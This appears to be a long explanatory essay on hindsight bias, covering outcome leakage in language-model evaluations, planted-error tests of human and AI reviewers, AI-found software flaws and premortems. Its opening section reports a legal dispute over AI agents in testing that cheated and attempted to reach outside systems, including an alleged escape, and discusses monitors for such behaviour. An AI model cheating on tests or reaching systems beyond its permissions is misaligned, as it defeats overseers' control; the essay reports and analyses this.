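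Messages in which employees raised concerns at the time would be stronger evidence than their present memories of what they thought. A court would need to know who received each message, what the sender proposed and why someone decided against it. A request to delay the July test until staff had explained an earlier escape would come close to proving California's case, but a general warning such as "We should be more careful with agents" would prove very little.

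A fair judgment also has to consider the concerns that came to nothing, which neither side has much reason to collect. Suppose a test has 20,000 agents, of which 10% cheat in some way and one in 1,000 tries to reach an outside system. A perfect monitor for cheating would send staff 2,000 alerts, and they could easily miss the 20 serious cases among them. A perfect monitor for attempts to reach outside systems would send only those 20. OpenAI's alleged failure to notice warning signs is much harder to excuse if the signs were a few attempts to reach outside systems than if they were signs of cheating in general.

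METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that these would establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether it had emerged suddenly. The last point affects how foreseeable the break-in was, because earlier tests would have given OpenAI less reason to worry if the same models had behaved well until July than if the misbehaviour had grown steadily for months.

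Both sides say they want the facts to come out. Pusateri told reporters that OpenAI has engaged constructively with California Attorney General Bonta's office. Bonta complains that he has received little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The attorneys general of Iowa and 15 other states have separately demanded that OpenAI preserve its safety policies and records of its testing procedures, according to Forkast.

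If California's description is accurate, OpenAI is withholding the evidence that could best support an honest defence that the attack looks foreseeable only in hindsight. But the state would also have called the attack "entirely foreseeable" before seeing the documents that could prove it. Like the jurors in the drawbridge experiment, the state made that judgment after the harm had happened.

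## Testing AI reviewers on past failures whose outcome they know

A tempting way to test whether AI could have prevented a disaster like Buncefield is to give a language model the safety report that the depot's operator submitted in 2003, tell it that the year is 2003 and ask whether it would approve the depot. Suppose the model objects that an overflowing tank could produce a huge cloud of vapour that could then explode. The report didn't cover this, so the model looks like a better reviewer than the people who wrote it.

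If an AI model objects to a report on a depot that later exploded, this proves little, because the model has probably read about the explosion in its training data. Outcome leakage occurs when a model is asked to judge as of a certain date but uses knowledge from after it. The tester also chose this report because the depot exploded, so a model that objects to every depot would pass, and the test wouldn't show how many harmless depots it rejects.

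Reading an AI reviewer's answer more closely doesn't show whether it inferred a past failure or remembered it from its training data. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found that models could recall exact economic figures from the period their training data covered. They argue that once a model has seen an outcome, any forecast it makes of that outcome could come from either skill or memory.

One way to check whether a model is using later knowledge is to test it on events that nobody could have predicted. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) had models read a company's earnings call and list the risks it faced, a task similar to listing the failure modes of a design. If a model reads a call from early 2019 and lists a pandemic that will close the company's shops, it is probably using later knowledge. Sarkar and Vafa found evidence that models did this,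 both in the earnings-call task and when predicting election winners from candidates' biographies. But their method can't help with flaws that a good engineer might have found, because a model could raise the same objection through skill or from memory.

### What a date alone can do

A model may be able to use what it knows about a disaster without being given its name. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tested whether a date is enough. Models read a monthly snapshot of the US economy, with only the figures published by then, and wrote eight hypotheses about where the market was heading. The snapshots covered 258 months from January 2005 to June 2026, and Jia prepared each in four versions.

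| Version | What the model saw |
|---|---|
| Date shown | The figures, the date and background details from the period |
| Date only | The figures and the date |
| Date masked | The figures, without the date or details that could identify it |
| False date | The figures, with a date 66 months off |

Jia counted how many of the hypotheses were pessimistic in 11 crisis months, such as those of the 2008 financial crisis, and in 36 calm months. The main measure is

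date effect = (crisis − calm, date only) − (crisis − calm, date masked)

Suppose that when a model sees the date, 70% of its hypotheses for crisis months are pessimistic, compared with 30% for calm months, a gap of 40 percentage points. If masking the date reduces the gap to 10 points, the date effect is 30 points.

Jia tested 15 models from seven companies. The date effect appeared in all six models from 2026, four of the five from 2025 and none of the three from 2024 where it could be measured. It ranged from 14 to 42 points in the ten models that showed it. A fourth model from 2024 gave usable answers only about half the time. Jia left it out because its few comparable answers covered just three crisis months, though they would have produced the largest effect of all.

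The false dates had a similar effect, and models that read calm figures under a crisis date tended to predict a crisis. Jia scored the same answers by the false date and by the true one, and in the same ten models the pessimism matched the false date. The difference was largest for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, at about 50 points.

Jia also tested the models on months after each one's memory ended, when a date should not trigger any recall of events. For those months, adding the date changed the share of pessimistic hypotheses by at most about 7 percentage points in either direction.

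Not all of the date effect is hindsight. Anyone who knew the date was November 2008 also knew that banks were in trouble, so a careful forecaster would have been gloomier than the figures alone justified. Jia therefore describes the leak as knowledge of the period, not necessarily recall of the outcome. Among the 12 models whose knowledge cutoff Jia could date, all those with cutoffs in May 2024 or later showed the effect and the others did not. The reason is unclear, and could be more recent training text or some other change in training.

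The measured effect can also depend on a model's numerical precision. When Jia ran Qwen3.6-27B at a higher precision, its date effect fell from 19 points to 6 and was no longer statistically significant. A company testing an AI reviewer should therefore test the exact version it plans to use.

The task was economic forecasting, with a smaller check on government bond yields, so any conclusion about design review is an inference. A model that reads "Fukushima Daiichi, 2008" will very likely connect the plant with a tsunami. The date on a drawing of an ordinary swimming pool probably matters much less, because no famous accident is associated with it.

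### Telling a model to forget

Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and researchers have given language models the same instruction. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, tested this instruction on four tasks. In one, they told models to imagine that it was a week, a month or a year before an unexpected event, such as a disaster, and asked for the event's exact date. A correct date counted as leakage. The table shows the leakage rate when the imagined date was a week before the event.

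| Model | No further instruction | Told not to use later information | Asked to check its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 38.0% | 34.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.3% | 26.7% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.4% | 97.7% | 20.0% |

Leakage was usually lower when the imagined date was further from the event. With no further instruction, GPT-4o's rate fell from 67.3% at a distance of one week to 12.1% at one year. All of these models date from 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. The example question printed by Liu and colleagues also has a mistake. The imagined date is 28 January 2012, and the model is asked when the cruise ship Costa Concordia ran aground, which had already happened two weeks earlier. If the test contained many such questions, some of the "leaks" would be legitimate answers.

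A low leakage rate can also be misleading. In another task, models predicted share prices a year ahead, and a prediction within 3% of the real price counted as leakage. Telling GPT-4o not to use later information cut its leakage rate from 87% to 7%. But its average distance from human analysts' forecasts rose from about $72 to $491, so it had mostly switched to bad guesses. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better. Its leakage rate fell from 36% to 6%, and its average distance from the analysts' forecasts rose only from $78 to $85.

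When models had to list notable research papers published before a given date, no instruction brought leakage below 38%. In a fourth task, models wrote facts about a topic as of an earlier year, and leakage ranged from 10% to 24% across the instructions.

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared pretending not to know an outcome with truly not knowing it. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The answers to 201 were known before any model's training data ended, and the other 276 only after all the models' training data had ended. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the models could follow this instruction, they should have done about equally well on both sets.

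Li and colleagues scored each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Models did much better on the older questions, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap. Jia's "52% performance gap" is the share of that gap that remained, though readers could mistake it for 52 points of accuracy. The remaining gap in scores was 0.086 for models trained to reason at length and 0.064 for the others.

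People who forecast both sets before the outcomes were known scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, which suggests the newer questions were not much harder. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, a period covered by DeepSeek-V3.2's training data but not by GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, although it did slightly worse on questions that postdated both models' training data.

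The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that models are worse at suppressing knowledge of heavily reported events. If so, famous disasters are especially poor subjects for retrospective tests.

Reading the models' reasoning did not reliably reveal the problem. When they had to reason step by step, the reasoning-trained models avoided mentioning later facts in 98.8% of cases, yet their remaining gap was larger than that of the other models. Some leaks were obvious. Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted with certainty that a new country would join NATO in 2023, citing ratification by Turkey and Hungary. Other cases are impossible to judge individually. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance to a lasting ceasefire in Ukraine by January 2024, reasoning that such ceasefires rarely come within a year. Li and colleagues suspect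 that this reasoning was a justification for an answer the model had already learned, but a sensible forecaster who didn't know the outcome could have written the same thing.

A model can also use knowledge that resulted from an accident without mentioning the accident itself. Gao, Zhang and colleagues therefore tested causally related knowledge separately from direct facts in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*. In a design review, such knowledge could include a safety rule that regulators introduced after the accident. A model that applies the rule to the old design will appear to have foreseen the failure.

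### Checking each reason for later knowledge

Another approach is to check the reasons a model gives for its prediction. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split each explanation into single factual claims and searched the web to find when each claim first became public. They then estimated how much each claim mattered by adding it to different combinations of the others and averaging how far the prediction moved. Their leakage rate is the share of this influence that comes from leaked claims, meaning those that rely on later knowledge. If three claims move a prediction by 6, 3 and 1 points and only the first is leaked, the rate is 60%.

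The researchers applied this to 350 past cases, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They also built a filter that removes leaked claims and lets the model search for older evidence and try again. The final prediction uses only claims that passed the check. The table gives results for 152 basketball contracts and for 100 rankings of shares by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020, when the Covid pandemic began.

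| Approach | Leakage, contracts | Average error, contracts | Leakage, shares | Correlation with the true ranking, shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of a date | 24.0% | 26% | 17.1% | 0.54 |
| Told to use only earlier information | 16.9% | 34% | 3.4% | 0.52 |
| Leaked claims filtered out | 6.0% | 38% | 0.1% | 0.17 |

When the model ranked shares, telling it to use only earlier information removed 80% of the measured leakage, but the rankings stayed almost as accurate. Nobody in December 2019 could have known which companies a pandemic would favour, so the model was probably still using later knowledge without stating it. Filtering the claims reduced accuracy much more, as it should.

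In the remaining 98 cases, on US Supreme Court rulings, leakage was below 1% with every approach and accuracy changed little. Zhang and colleagues explain that lawyers can argue from precedents available long before a ruling. Leakage could also be low because the model didn't state what it knew, but its forecasts were only modestly better than always answering 50%, so it can't have made much use of the real rulings.

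Checking for facts that emerged only after the accident would work poorly on a design review. Anyone with the wiring diagram could have verified beforehand that "the chlorine pump keeps running when the circulation pump stops," so the check would let that statement through. Knowing about the accident lets the model pick that statement out of several hundred true ones about the pool, and the check can't detect this.

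### Medical records written after the diagnosis

Medicine is a closer comparison to design review, because someone selects what goes into a patient's file. In *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning*, Matsuura and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to a language model's judgment when it also sees data from a patient's future. Ling's *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) cites this work and Fischhoff's as evidence that later information can change judgments. If a hospital gives a model the full record and asks whether a doctor missed a diagnosis, the model is doing an informed review, so its answer is weak evidence of what another doctor would have noticed at the time.

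Removing later test results from the record may not be enough. Researchers often test medical AI on cases built from discharge summaries, which hospital staff write after they know the diagnosis. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured how much this helps the models. They selected 27,489 emergency admissions to a US hospital and compared different descriptions of the same patients. Four language models had to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses.

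| What the models read | Correct, 1,053 test patients | Correct, 1,091 other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Information recorded on arrival, plus earlier medical history | 25.4% | 25.0% |
| A case summary of the kind used in AI tests | 39.7% | 36.2% |
| The patient's history from the discharge summary | 45.3% | 43.1% |

Test builders usually filter out cases that name the diagnosis, but the gaps did not shrink when Zhu and colleagues deleted diagnostic terms from every version. The remaining text had strong clues, such as "melena" (black stools, a sign of bleeding in the gut). A patient might have mentioned this on arrival, or the writer might have included it because it fitted the diagnosis. The hospital data had no notes from the first bedside conversation, so the gaps are an upper bound on the effect of hindsight.

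If a model reads the discharge summary and identifies a bleed that an emergency doctor missed, part of its success may be due to whoever wrote the summary. A fair comparison would give the model only what the doctor had when the patient arrived, including what the patient said. The better case text hardly changed the ranking of six AI agents, so these tests may still help a hospital choose between models, but they are much less suitable for comparing a model with the doctor who missed the bleed.

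The same tests often use a second model to invent results for examinations that the real patient never had. Test builders worry that a model that knows the diagnosis will reveal it, but telling the model the diagnosis made invented laboratory results at most 1.4 percentage points more revealing. The case description mattered far more. Someone preparing an accident file for an AI reviewer could make the same mistake by deleting the word "explosion" but leaving in documents that an inquiry selected because of the explosion.

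With a complete file, the model also doesn't have to decide what information to request. Ling had GPT-5.5 diagnose 181 patients by requesting one piece of evidence at a time. In the comparison condition, the model first saw the complete case without the diagnosis and picked out the most useful facts. A fresh session then diagnosed the patient from those facts.

After three requests, the model was right in 33.1% of cases when it had to ask for facts as it went along and in 73.5% when it had chosen them from the complete case. Repeated or unsuccessful requests explain some of the difference, since three requests produced only 2.1 new facts on average. But when Ling equalized the number of facts, the model was still right in 33.1% of cases when asking and 63.0% when choosing from the complete case. In about 65% of cases, the model did not obtain the fact it later considered most important within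 six requests. Offering a menu of possible requests didn't help.

Ling used only cases that the model could diagnose with all the information, so these percentages are not its general accuracy. The gap still matters for missed diagnoses, because a model given the finished record may well be right that the doctor should have ordered a certain scan, but might not have ordered it in the doctor's place. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, reports a similar pattern in 21 models, which reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time with all the relevant information but did poorly at the earlier steps. In the swimming pool example, the engineer had to ask for the wiring diagram, so a test that supplies it leaves out the hardest part of the task.

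### What each remedy leaves unsolved

The most direct remedy is to test a model on events from after its training cutoff, the date on which its training data end. Li and colleagues recommend this, as does FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems. Published cutoffs are approximate, so testers should leave a margin after them. Jia found that the knowledge of five of seven models seemed to end three to eight months before the published date, while one model still recalled events from a month after it.

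Web searches can also reveal the outcome. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) describes tests in which models predicted the success of drug targets, the molecules in the body that a drug acts on. Current evidence improved their predictions substantially, mainly because it included the later trial itself. Evidence available at the time of the forecast added little. The tests covered only open models of up to 70 billion parameters, which did not reason before answering.

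For design review, the bigger difficulty is finding enough failures that the model doesn't already know about. Serious accidents are rare, and investigators can take years to establish the cause, by which time the first reports may be in new models' training data. If an inquiry assembled the case file, its choice of documents may also reflect hindsight, even when the model doesn't know the outcome. Testers could instead have the model review current designs, store its objections and wait, but most of the designs will never fail.

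**Models trained only on older text.** A model trained only on text written before 2000 can't have learned about Buncefield. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) introduces a family of such models and acknowledges that they perform worse than current ones. If one of them misses a flaw, that is weak evidence that a strong reviewer would have missed it too. If it finds the flaw, the result is impressive, provided that the model doesn't object to everything.

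Comparing an old model with a new one doesn't isolate the effect of leakage either. *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (2026) uses GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as a comparison and warns that differences in quality and subject knowledge also affect the result. The newer model may do better because its training data included the outcome or because it is a better model.

Masking names and dates can make a case harder to recognise, but some models are good at working out what is missing. GPT-5.5 identified the right year for every masked economic snapshot from before its cutoff. Qwen3.6-27B identified the right year for only 9% of months, yet showed a clear date effect when it saw the date.

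An AI reviewer could easily recognise a nuclear plant on Japan's coast with six reactors, four of them on ground 10 metres above the sea, even if the plant's name were removed. Removing the ground heights as well would hide its identity better, but the reviewer needs them to find the flaw.

A model can try to blind itself by disregarding later knowledge or checking its own answer for it. This takes little effort and sometimes reduces leakage a lot, but in Li and colleagues' tests, about half of the advantage from later knowledge remained, and nobody could see it in the models' reasoning.

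Stronger filters have their own drawbacks. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes an attempt to remove outcome information from the internal features that a fact-checking system uses. A small amount of that information remained at every setting the researchers tried. They also limited the evidence to what was available before each claim, which left 54% of the claims in one dataset with no evidence. If accuracy falls in such a test, the drop may come from less hindsight or from less evidence. An investigator who removes everything written after an accident could face the same problem, especially if the original records are incomplete.

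**Sound designs as controls.** As in a blind review of mammograms, an AI test can include designs that never failed. Only this remedy measures the false alarm rate, so it can reveal that a model objects to everything. It doesn't prevent leakage, and it can make a model that remembers the failures look better. Suppose a test has 20 famous failures and 180 sound designs. A model that recognises all 20 failures and objects to only nine of the sound designs will have a catch rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 5%, even if it couldn't find any flaws in a new design.

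A variation on Jia's false dates could help detect this. The tester would take the design that failed, repair the flaw and leave everything else alone. In the pool example, the tester could add a switch that stops the chlorine pump whenever the water stops flowing. A model that still raises the same objection has overlooked the repair, so it is probably recalling the accident or objecting to pools in general. If the model drops the objection, it has at least read the design, although recalling the accident may still have led it to check that part.

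To choose controls, a tester also has to know which designs are sound. Before December 2005, a tester might reasonably have used Buncefield as a control, and would then have counted a correct warning about the tank as a false alarm.

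## Would better reviewers catch the flaws in AI-generated plans?

When people worry that an AI system might produce a dangerous design or plan, a common answer is that competent reviewers will check it first. Past failures seem to support this, through an inference that runs roughly as follows:

1. The flaws behind past failures look obvious once we know about them.
2. So competent reviewers should have seen them.
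3. So better reviewers would catch most flaws like these.
4. So review can make AI-generated plans safe.

The opening observation is true, but each "so" adds a claim that needs its own evidence. A flaw may look obvious only because the observer knows where to look, and at least 45% of the informed radiologists' "missed" verdicts in the Norwegian mammogram study depended on what they knew. To show that a competent reviewer should have seen a flaw, critics need something like a blind review, or a dated and specific warning such as Tepco's tsunami estimate. Sometimes they have such evidence, and in those cases somebody did fail. But it shows only that people could have caught one particular flaw, and doesn't establish what share of flaws reviewers catch.

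### Disasters show only the flaws that passed review

Accident investigators study flaws that got past every reviewer. The flaws that reviewers stopped cause no accidents and often leave no trace except a corrected drawing. Nobody can work out a catch rate from disasters alone, because that also requires knowing how many flaws reviewers caught.

Suppose an engineering office receives designs with 1,000 flaws in total, of which 900 are obvious and 100 are subtle. Its reviewers catch 95% of the obvious flaws and 10% of the subtle ones, or 865 altogether. The 135 they miss include 45 obvious flaws and 90 subtle ones.

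Someone who sees only those 135 missed flaws may think the office is careless, and can point to 45 embarrassing examples as evidence. The office's managers might reply that their reviewers catch 86.5% of flaws. That is true but not very reassuring, because most of the remaining flaws are of a kind reviewers catch only one time in ten. If the managers hire a second team exactly as good as the first, it will catch about 52 of the 135, or 38%. A third team would catch about 12% of what is left.

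Most flaws that reviewers miss never cause an accident, because something else has to go wrong too. At Buncefield, the disabled switch mattered that night because the gauge had stuck. The flaws that lead to disasters are therefore an unrepresentative sample even of those that reviewers miss.

To fix this step, an organisation has to record the flaws its reviewers catch as well as those found later. The resulting catch rate will still be too high, because some missed flaws won't have been found yet.

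### Three reviewers who each catch 30%

An error in the catch rate matters more when an organisation relies on several reviewers. Suppose each reviewer really catches 30% of serious flaws, but people who have studied past failures in hindsight believe the figure is 60%. If three reviewers work independently, a flaw gets through only when all three miss it:

believed: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or about 6%

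actual: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, or about 34%

If an AI system writes 1,000 plans and 200 of them contain a serious flaw, the managers will expect about 13 flawed plans to get through, but about 69 will. They would need eight reviewers to get the miss rate they expected.

This assumes that the reviewers' misses are unrelated, which is optimistic. Suppose instead that each reviewer catches 60% of one half of the flaws and none of the other half, perhaps because they all learned to check the same things. Each still catches 30% overall, but three of them together miss

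(0.5 × 0.064) + (0.5 × 1) = 0.532, or about 53%

Adding more reviewers of the same kind can never bring this below 50%, but it will produce more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 5% of harmless items, three independent reviewers will together wrongly flag about 14%.

### Errors planted for human reviewers

The 30% in this example is close to what journal reviewers achieve. In a study published in 1998, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues put eight errors into a paper that the medical journal BMJ was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied found two errors on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference.

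In a larger test in 2008, Schroter and colleagues gave 607 reviewers three reports of medical trials, each with nine major errors added, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on failures in academic publishing, reports that the average number of errors found per paper ranged from 2.58 to 3.0. Reviewers therefore caught 29–33% of the errors on average.

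These figures may understate what the reviewers could do. A journal reviewer who has found two fatal errors can reasonably recommend rejection and stop reading, even though a complete list of flaws would require reading on. Reviewers of a chemical plant might also take more care than reviewers of a paper. Still, these reviewers knew the field and had the whole text, and they missed about 70% of the major errors.

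It is also unclear how to get better reviewers. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, pooled four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found that training did not improve their reports, although the trials varied a lot and the estimate was imprecise. *Peer Review* describes a study by Callaham and Tercier (2007), which found that no identifiable type of formal training or experience predicted how well reviewers performed. They suggested that journals rate reviews routinely. An organisation that wants better reviewers probably has to rate their work too, and choose them by those ratings rather than by their CVs.

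### Errors planted for AI reviewers

AI reviewers might be the better reviewers that the inference requires, and they have improved quickly. In 2025 they were poor. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a test with 91 real errors from 83 published papers. The original researchers had acknowledged every error, and each one had led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors and raised about 15 other flags for every one that matched a known error.

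A year later, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reported a test on 29 of SPOT's errors in mathematical proofs and equations. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) with a single request. The Paper Assistant Tool, which uses the same model but divides a paper into parts and applies more computation to the difficult ones, found 26 (89.7%).

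The improvement from 21.1% to 89.7% is smaller than it looks. Jayaram and colleagues scored answers more leniently, and they chose a type of error on which o3 had already done well, finding 62.6% in four attempts. The errors had also been public for some time, so outcome leakage is possible. Gemini may have read a retraction notice in training, or the tool may have found one through its use of Google search.

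Researchers can avoid that problem by planting new errors. Three studies from 2026 did this:

- Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, altered equations, claims, reasoning and experiments in papers from eight fields.
- Litvak, in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, partly by deleting important information.
- Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers that were newer than the training data of every model they used. They also ran the reviewers on unaltered copies.

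| Test | Errors | Best catch rate | Flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 91 real | 21.1% | 93.9% matched no known error |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 real, mathematical | 89.7% | Not measured |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Planted, eight fields | 71.6% | No rate, but a common complaint from users |
| Litvak | 100 planted, psychology | 71% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 planted | 70.6% | 2.8% clearly false |
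| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 planted | 81.1% | 13.0% clearly false |

In tests, the best AI systems caught more than twice the share of planted errors that the BMJ's reviewers caught. The papers and errors were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss. Models released since these tests probably do better.

Even so, knowing only that an AI reviewed a plan is very weak assurance. With the same one-sentence instruction, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers with one planted reasoning error each, and the best system caught 27% of the errors. Some errors appeared in the system's working notes but not in its final review.

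Zubeldia and colleagues also gave the models a short instruction that listed the four kinds of error to look for. GPT-5.5's catch rate in astrophysics rose from 60.5% to 68.9%, but the share of its flags that were clearly false rose from 8.7% to 17.1%. Like hindsight in an accident investigation, the list gives the reviewer a little advance knowledge of what to look for. Someone reviewing a new plan can't be sure that its flaws will fit the list.

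**Missing information.** Litvak counted seven errors that no system caught, all of them deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged its absence. Many design flaws are also omissions. The drawings in the swimming pool example lack a switch that stops the chlorine pump when the water stops.

Different AI reviewers can miss the same errors. Nguyen and colleagues ran six models in the same review system, and each caught between 33.0% and 71.6% of the planted errors. If their misses had been independent, about 0.7% of the errors would have escaped all six. Instead, 16.7% did, more than 20 times as many. Some of the planted errors may have been faulty or impossible to detect, but the result is a strong reason not to multiply miss rates together.

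Reviewers that work in different ways can catch more flaws together. Zubeldia and colleagues built Skepthical, a system that runs calculations and reads the cited papers, and compared it with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, working from detailed instructions. Skepthical caught 80% of numerical errors in astrophysics, and Claude Code caught 91%. On citation errors, they caught only 47% and 27%. Their misses were almost unrelated for both kinds of error, so together they would miss only about 2% of the numerical errors but still about 40% of the citation errors.

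Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, and a panel that consisted mostly of AI models judged only three to be clearly false. This low share of wrong flags is encouraging, but it isn't a false alarm rate, which would be the share of harmless items that were flagged. It also doesn't show how many of the valid flags were worth anyone's time. Litvak's best system wrote 512 comments on ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the comments that weren't about the planted errors were correct.

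Repeated attempts can also make a real flaw harder to spot. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten possible problems per attempt, with a 10% chance that the list includes the critical one. After ten attempts, someone has to read about 100 items, of which, on average, one is the critical problem. If the attempts are independent, there is still about a 35% chance that the critical problem isn't on any of the lists.

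### Finding a flaw and confirming it

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software. One had been in the operating system FreeBSD for 17 years, and another had been in OpenBSD for 27. The announcement started a dispute over whether much smaller models could have done the same.

Stanislav Fort, whose company AISLE sells a competing service, isolated the code relevant to the flaws that Anthropic had described and showed it to small, cheap models. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, but only one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, which was harder. He acknowledges that the models did not have to search a whole system, and argues that a well-designed search process matters more than the model.

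Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), from another security company, tested how much isolating the code had helped. It gave five models eight attempts each at the same two flaws, first with the whole file and then with only the function that contained the flaw. For the FreeBSD flaw, the three leading models behaved as follows:

| Model | Whole file | Only the relevant function |
|---|---|---|
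| GPT-5.4 | Main finding correct in 2 of 8 attempts | Recognised the flaw in all 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Right function in 7 of 8, but only after naming a different bug | Recognised the flaw in all 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Missed in all 8 | Recognised the flaw in all 8 |

With the whole OpenBSD file, only one of the 40 attempts gave the right function as its main finding. Even this test was easier than a real search, because somebody had already picked the file. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) notes that security tests vary widely in what they provide at the start, from all of a project's code to a description of the flaw or even the change that fixed it.

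An engineer who reads an accident report is in the same position as a model shown only the faulty function. The flaw may be easy to recognise, but that doesn't show that the engineer would have looked there without the report.

A high catch rate can also be less impressive than it seems, because a model may flag sound code too. At a reader's suggestion, Fort showed six of the models both the faulty FreeBSD code and the corrected version, three times each. They reported a flaw in all 18 trials with the faulty code and in 12 of 18 with the corrected code. Only one model was right every time. If one function in 100 had a flaw, and these rates applied to all of them, a flag would raise the probability of a flaw from 1% to only about 1.5%. Corrected code is probably harder to judge than ordinary code, so flags may be more informative in practice.

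A reviewer may correctly judge that a plan is flawed but give the wrong reasons. In *DREA* (2026), a study of AI systems that look for security flaws in Python programs, 26–55% of the correct detections came with faulty reasoning. Planners who act on such a warning might change a part of the plan that had no flaw.

### The PHP flaws

AI systems can find old flaws without anyone pointing to them. In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind nearly 70% of websites, fixed two critical, decades-old flaws. The security firm Calif had found one in August with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's Wiz team says it independently found both weeks later, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell*.

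This is much better evidence than a test on a famous past disaster, because the flaws were not public and the reviewers had to search for them. It is also hard to reconcile with the view that AI reviewers only confirm what people already know. Two teams found the same problem, which suggests that a skilled reviewer with a 2026 model could be expected to find it, although the teams used the same model and so were not fully independent.

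But success stories like PHP are a selected sample, and they don't show how many serious flaws the same audits missed or how many wrong reports people had to discard. Sabin notes in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (2026) that many AI-generated reports of security flaws have turned out to be minor or false. Calif used ordinary, publicly available models and said its knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the model.

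Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that the PHP Foundation says it found one of these flaws in 2024 but stalled for months. A better reviewer would have made little difference to that flaw in 2024, because the maintainers could not agree on a fix.

The episode also shows how to use hindsight well. The programmer Sebastian Bergmann worked out what the two flaws had in common and wrote a rule for it that a program could check. Two weeks after the October fixes, during a test of a different bug, that check pointed to a third critical flaw (Bergmann, 2026, *The wrong crash*). Knowing about past flaws gave the next reviewer something specific to look for, though it didn't prove that earlier reviewers had been careless.

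### From checking papers to making plans safe

Even an excellent catch rate doesn't make a plan safe. If a plan has five serious flaws and reviewers catch each one independently with a probability of 80%, they have about a 33% chance of catching all five, and somebody then has to fix them. Flaws may also remain after a strong reviewer gives a clean report. AISLE says it found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished its own scan. AISLE had a commercial reason to publicise this, but the general point doesn't depend on its motives.

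Papers and software are also unusually easy to review, because most of what matters is in the text, whereas a plan can fail because of something outside it. At Buncefield, reviewers could not have learned from the drawings that maintenance staff had left the padlock off the switch. To catch that kind of flaw, people have to test the equipment and watch what happens on site.

A company can also easily have a model rewrite an AI-generated plan, perhaps in an afternoon, until the reviewer stops objecting. This improves the plan if the rewrites fix the underlying problems. But the process may also select for a plan whose remaining flaws are the ones this reviewer can't see, and the reviewer's approval is then weaker evidence that the plan is sound than approval of the first draft would have been.

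The company could repair the inference by measuring its reviewers' catch rate on this job. It would take plans from the AI system it intends to use, plant flaws in some, including omissions, and mix them with plans it has good reason to think are sound. The whole team would review the plans together, so that the result reflects any shared blind spots, and the company would count what they catch and what they wrongly flag. If the team catches 95% of the serious flaws with a manageable number of false alarms, that is a good reason for confidence in similar plans, though the 5% it misses is a reason to start with a small trial that people can stop.

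### Imagining the failure first

A premortem is meant to give a team some of the benefits of hindsight before it carries out a plan. The psychologist Gary Klein described the method in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. A leader tells the team to imagine that the project has gone ahead and failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. The team then goes through everyone's reasons and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

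For the swimming pool, the leader might say, "It is a year from now, and the pool has closed after an accident. What happened?" People tend to build a causal story that leads to a known outcome. This habit distorts judgment after a real accident, but here it may produce a useful list of ways the plan could fail while there is still time to act. The exercise also makes it acceptable to criticise a plan that the boss likes.

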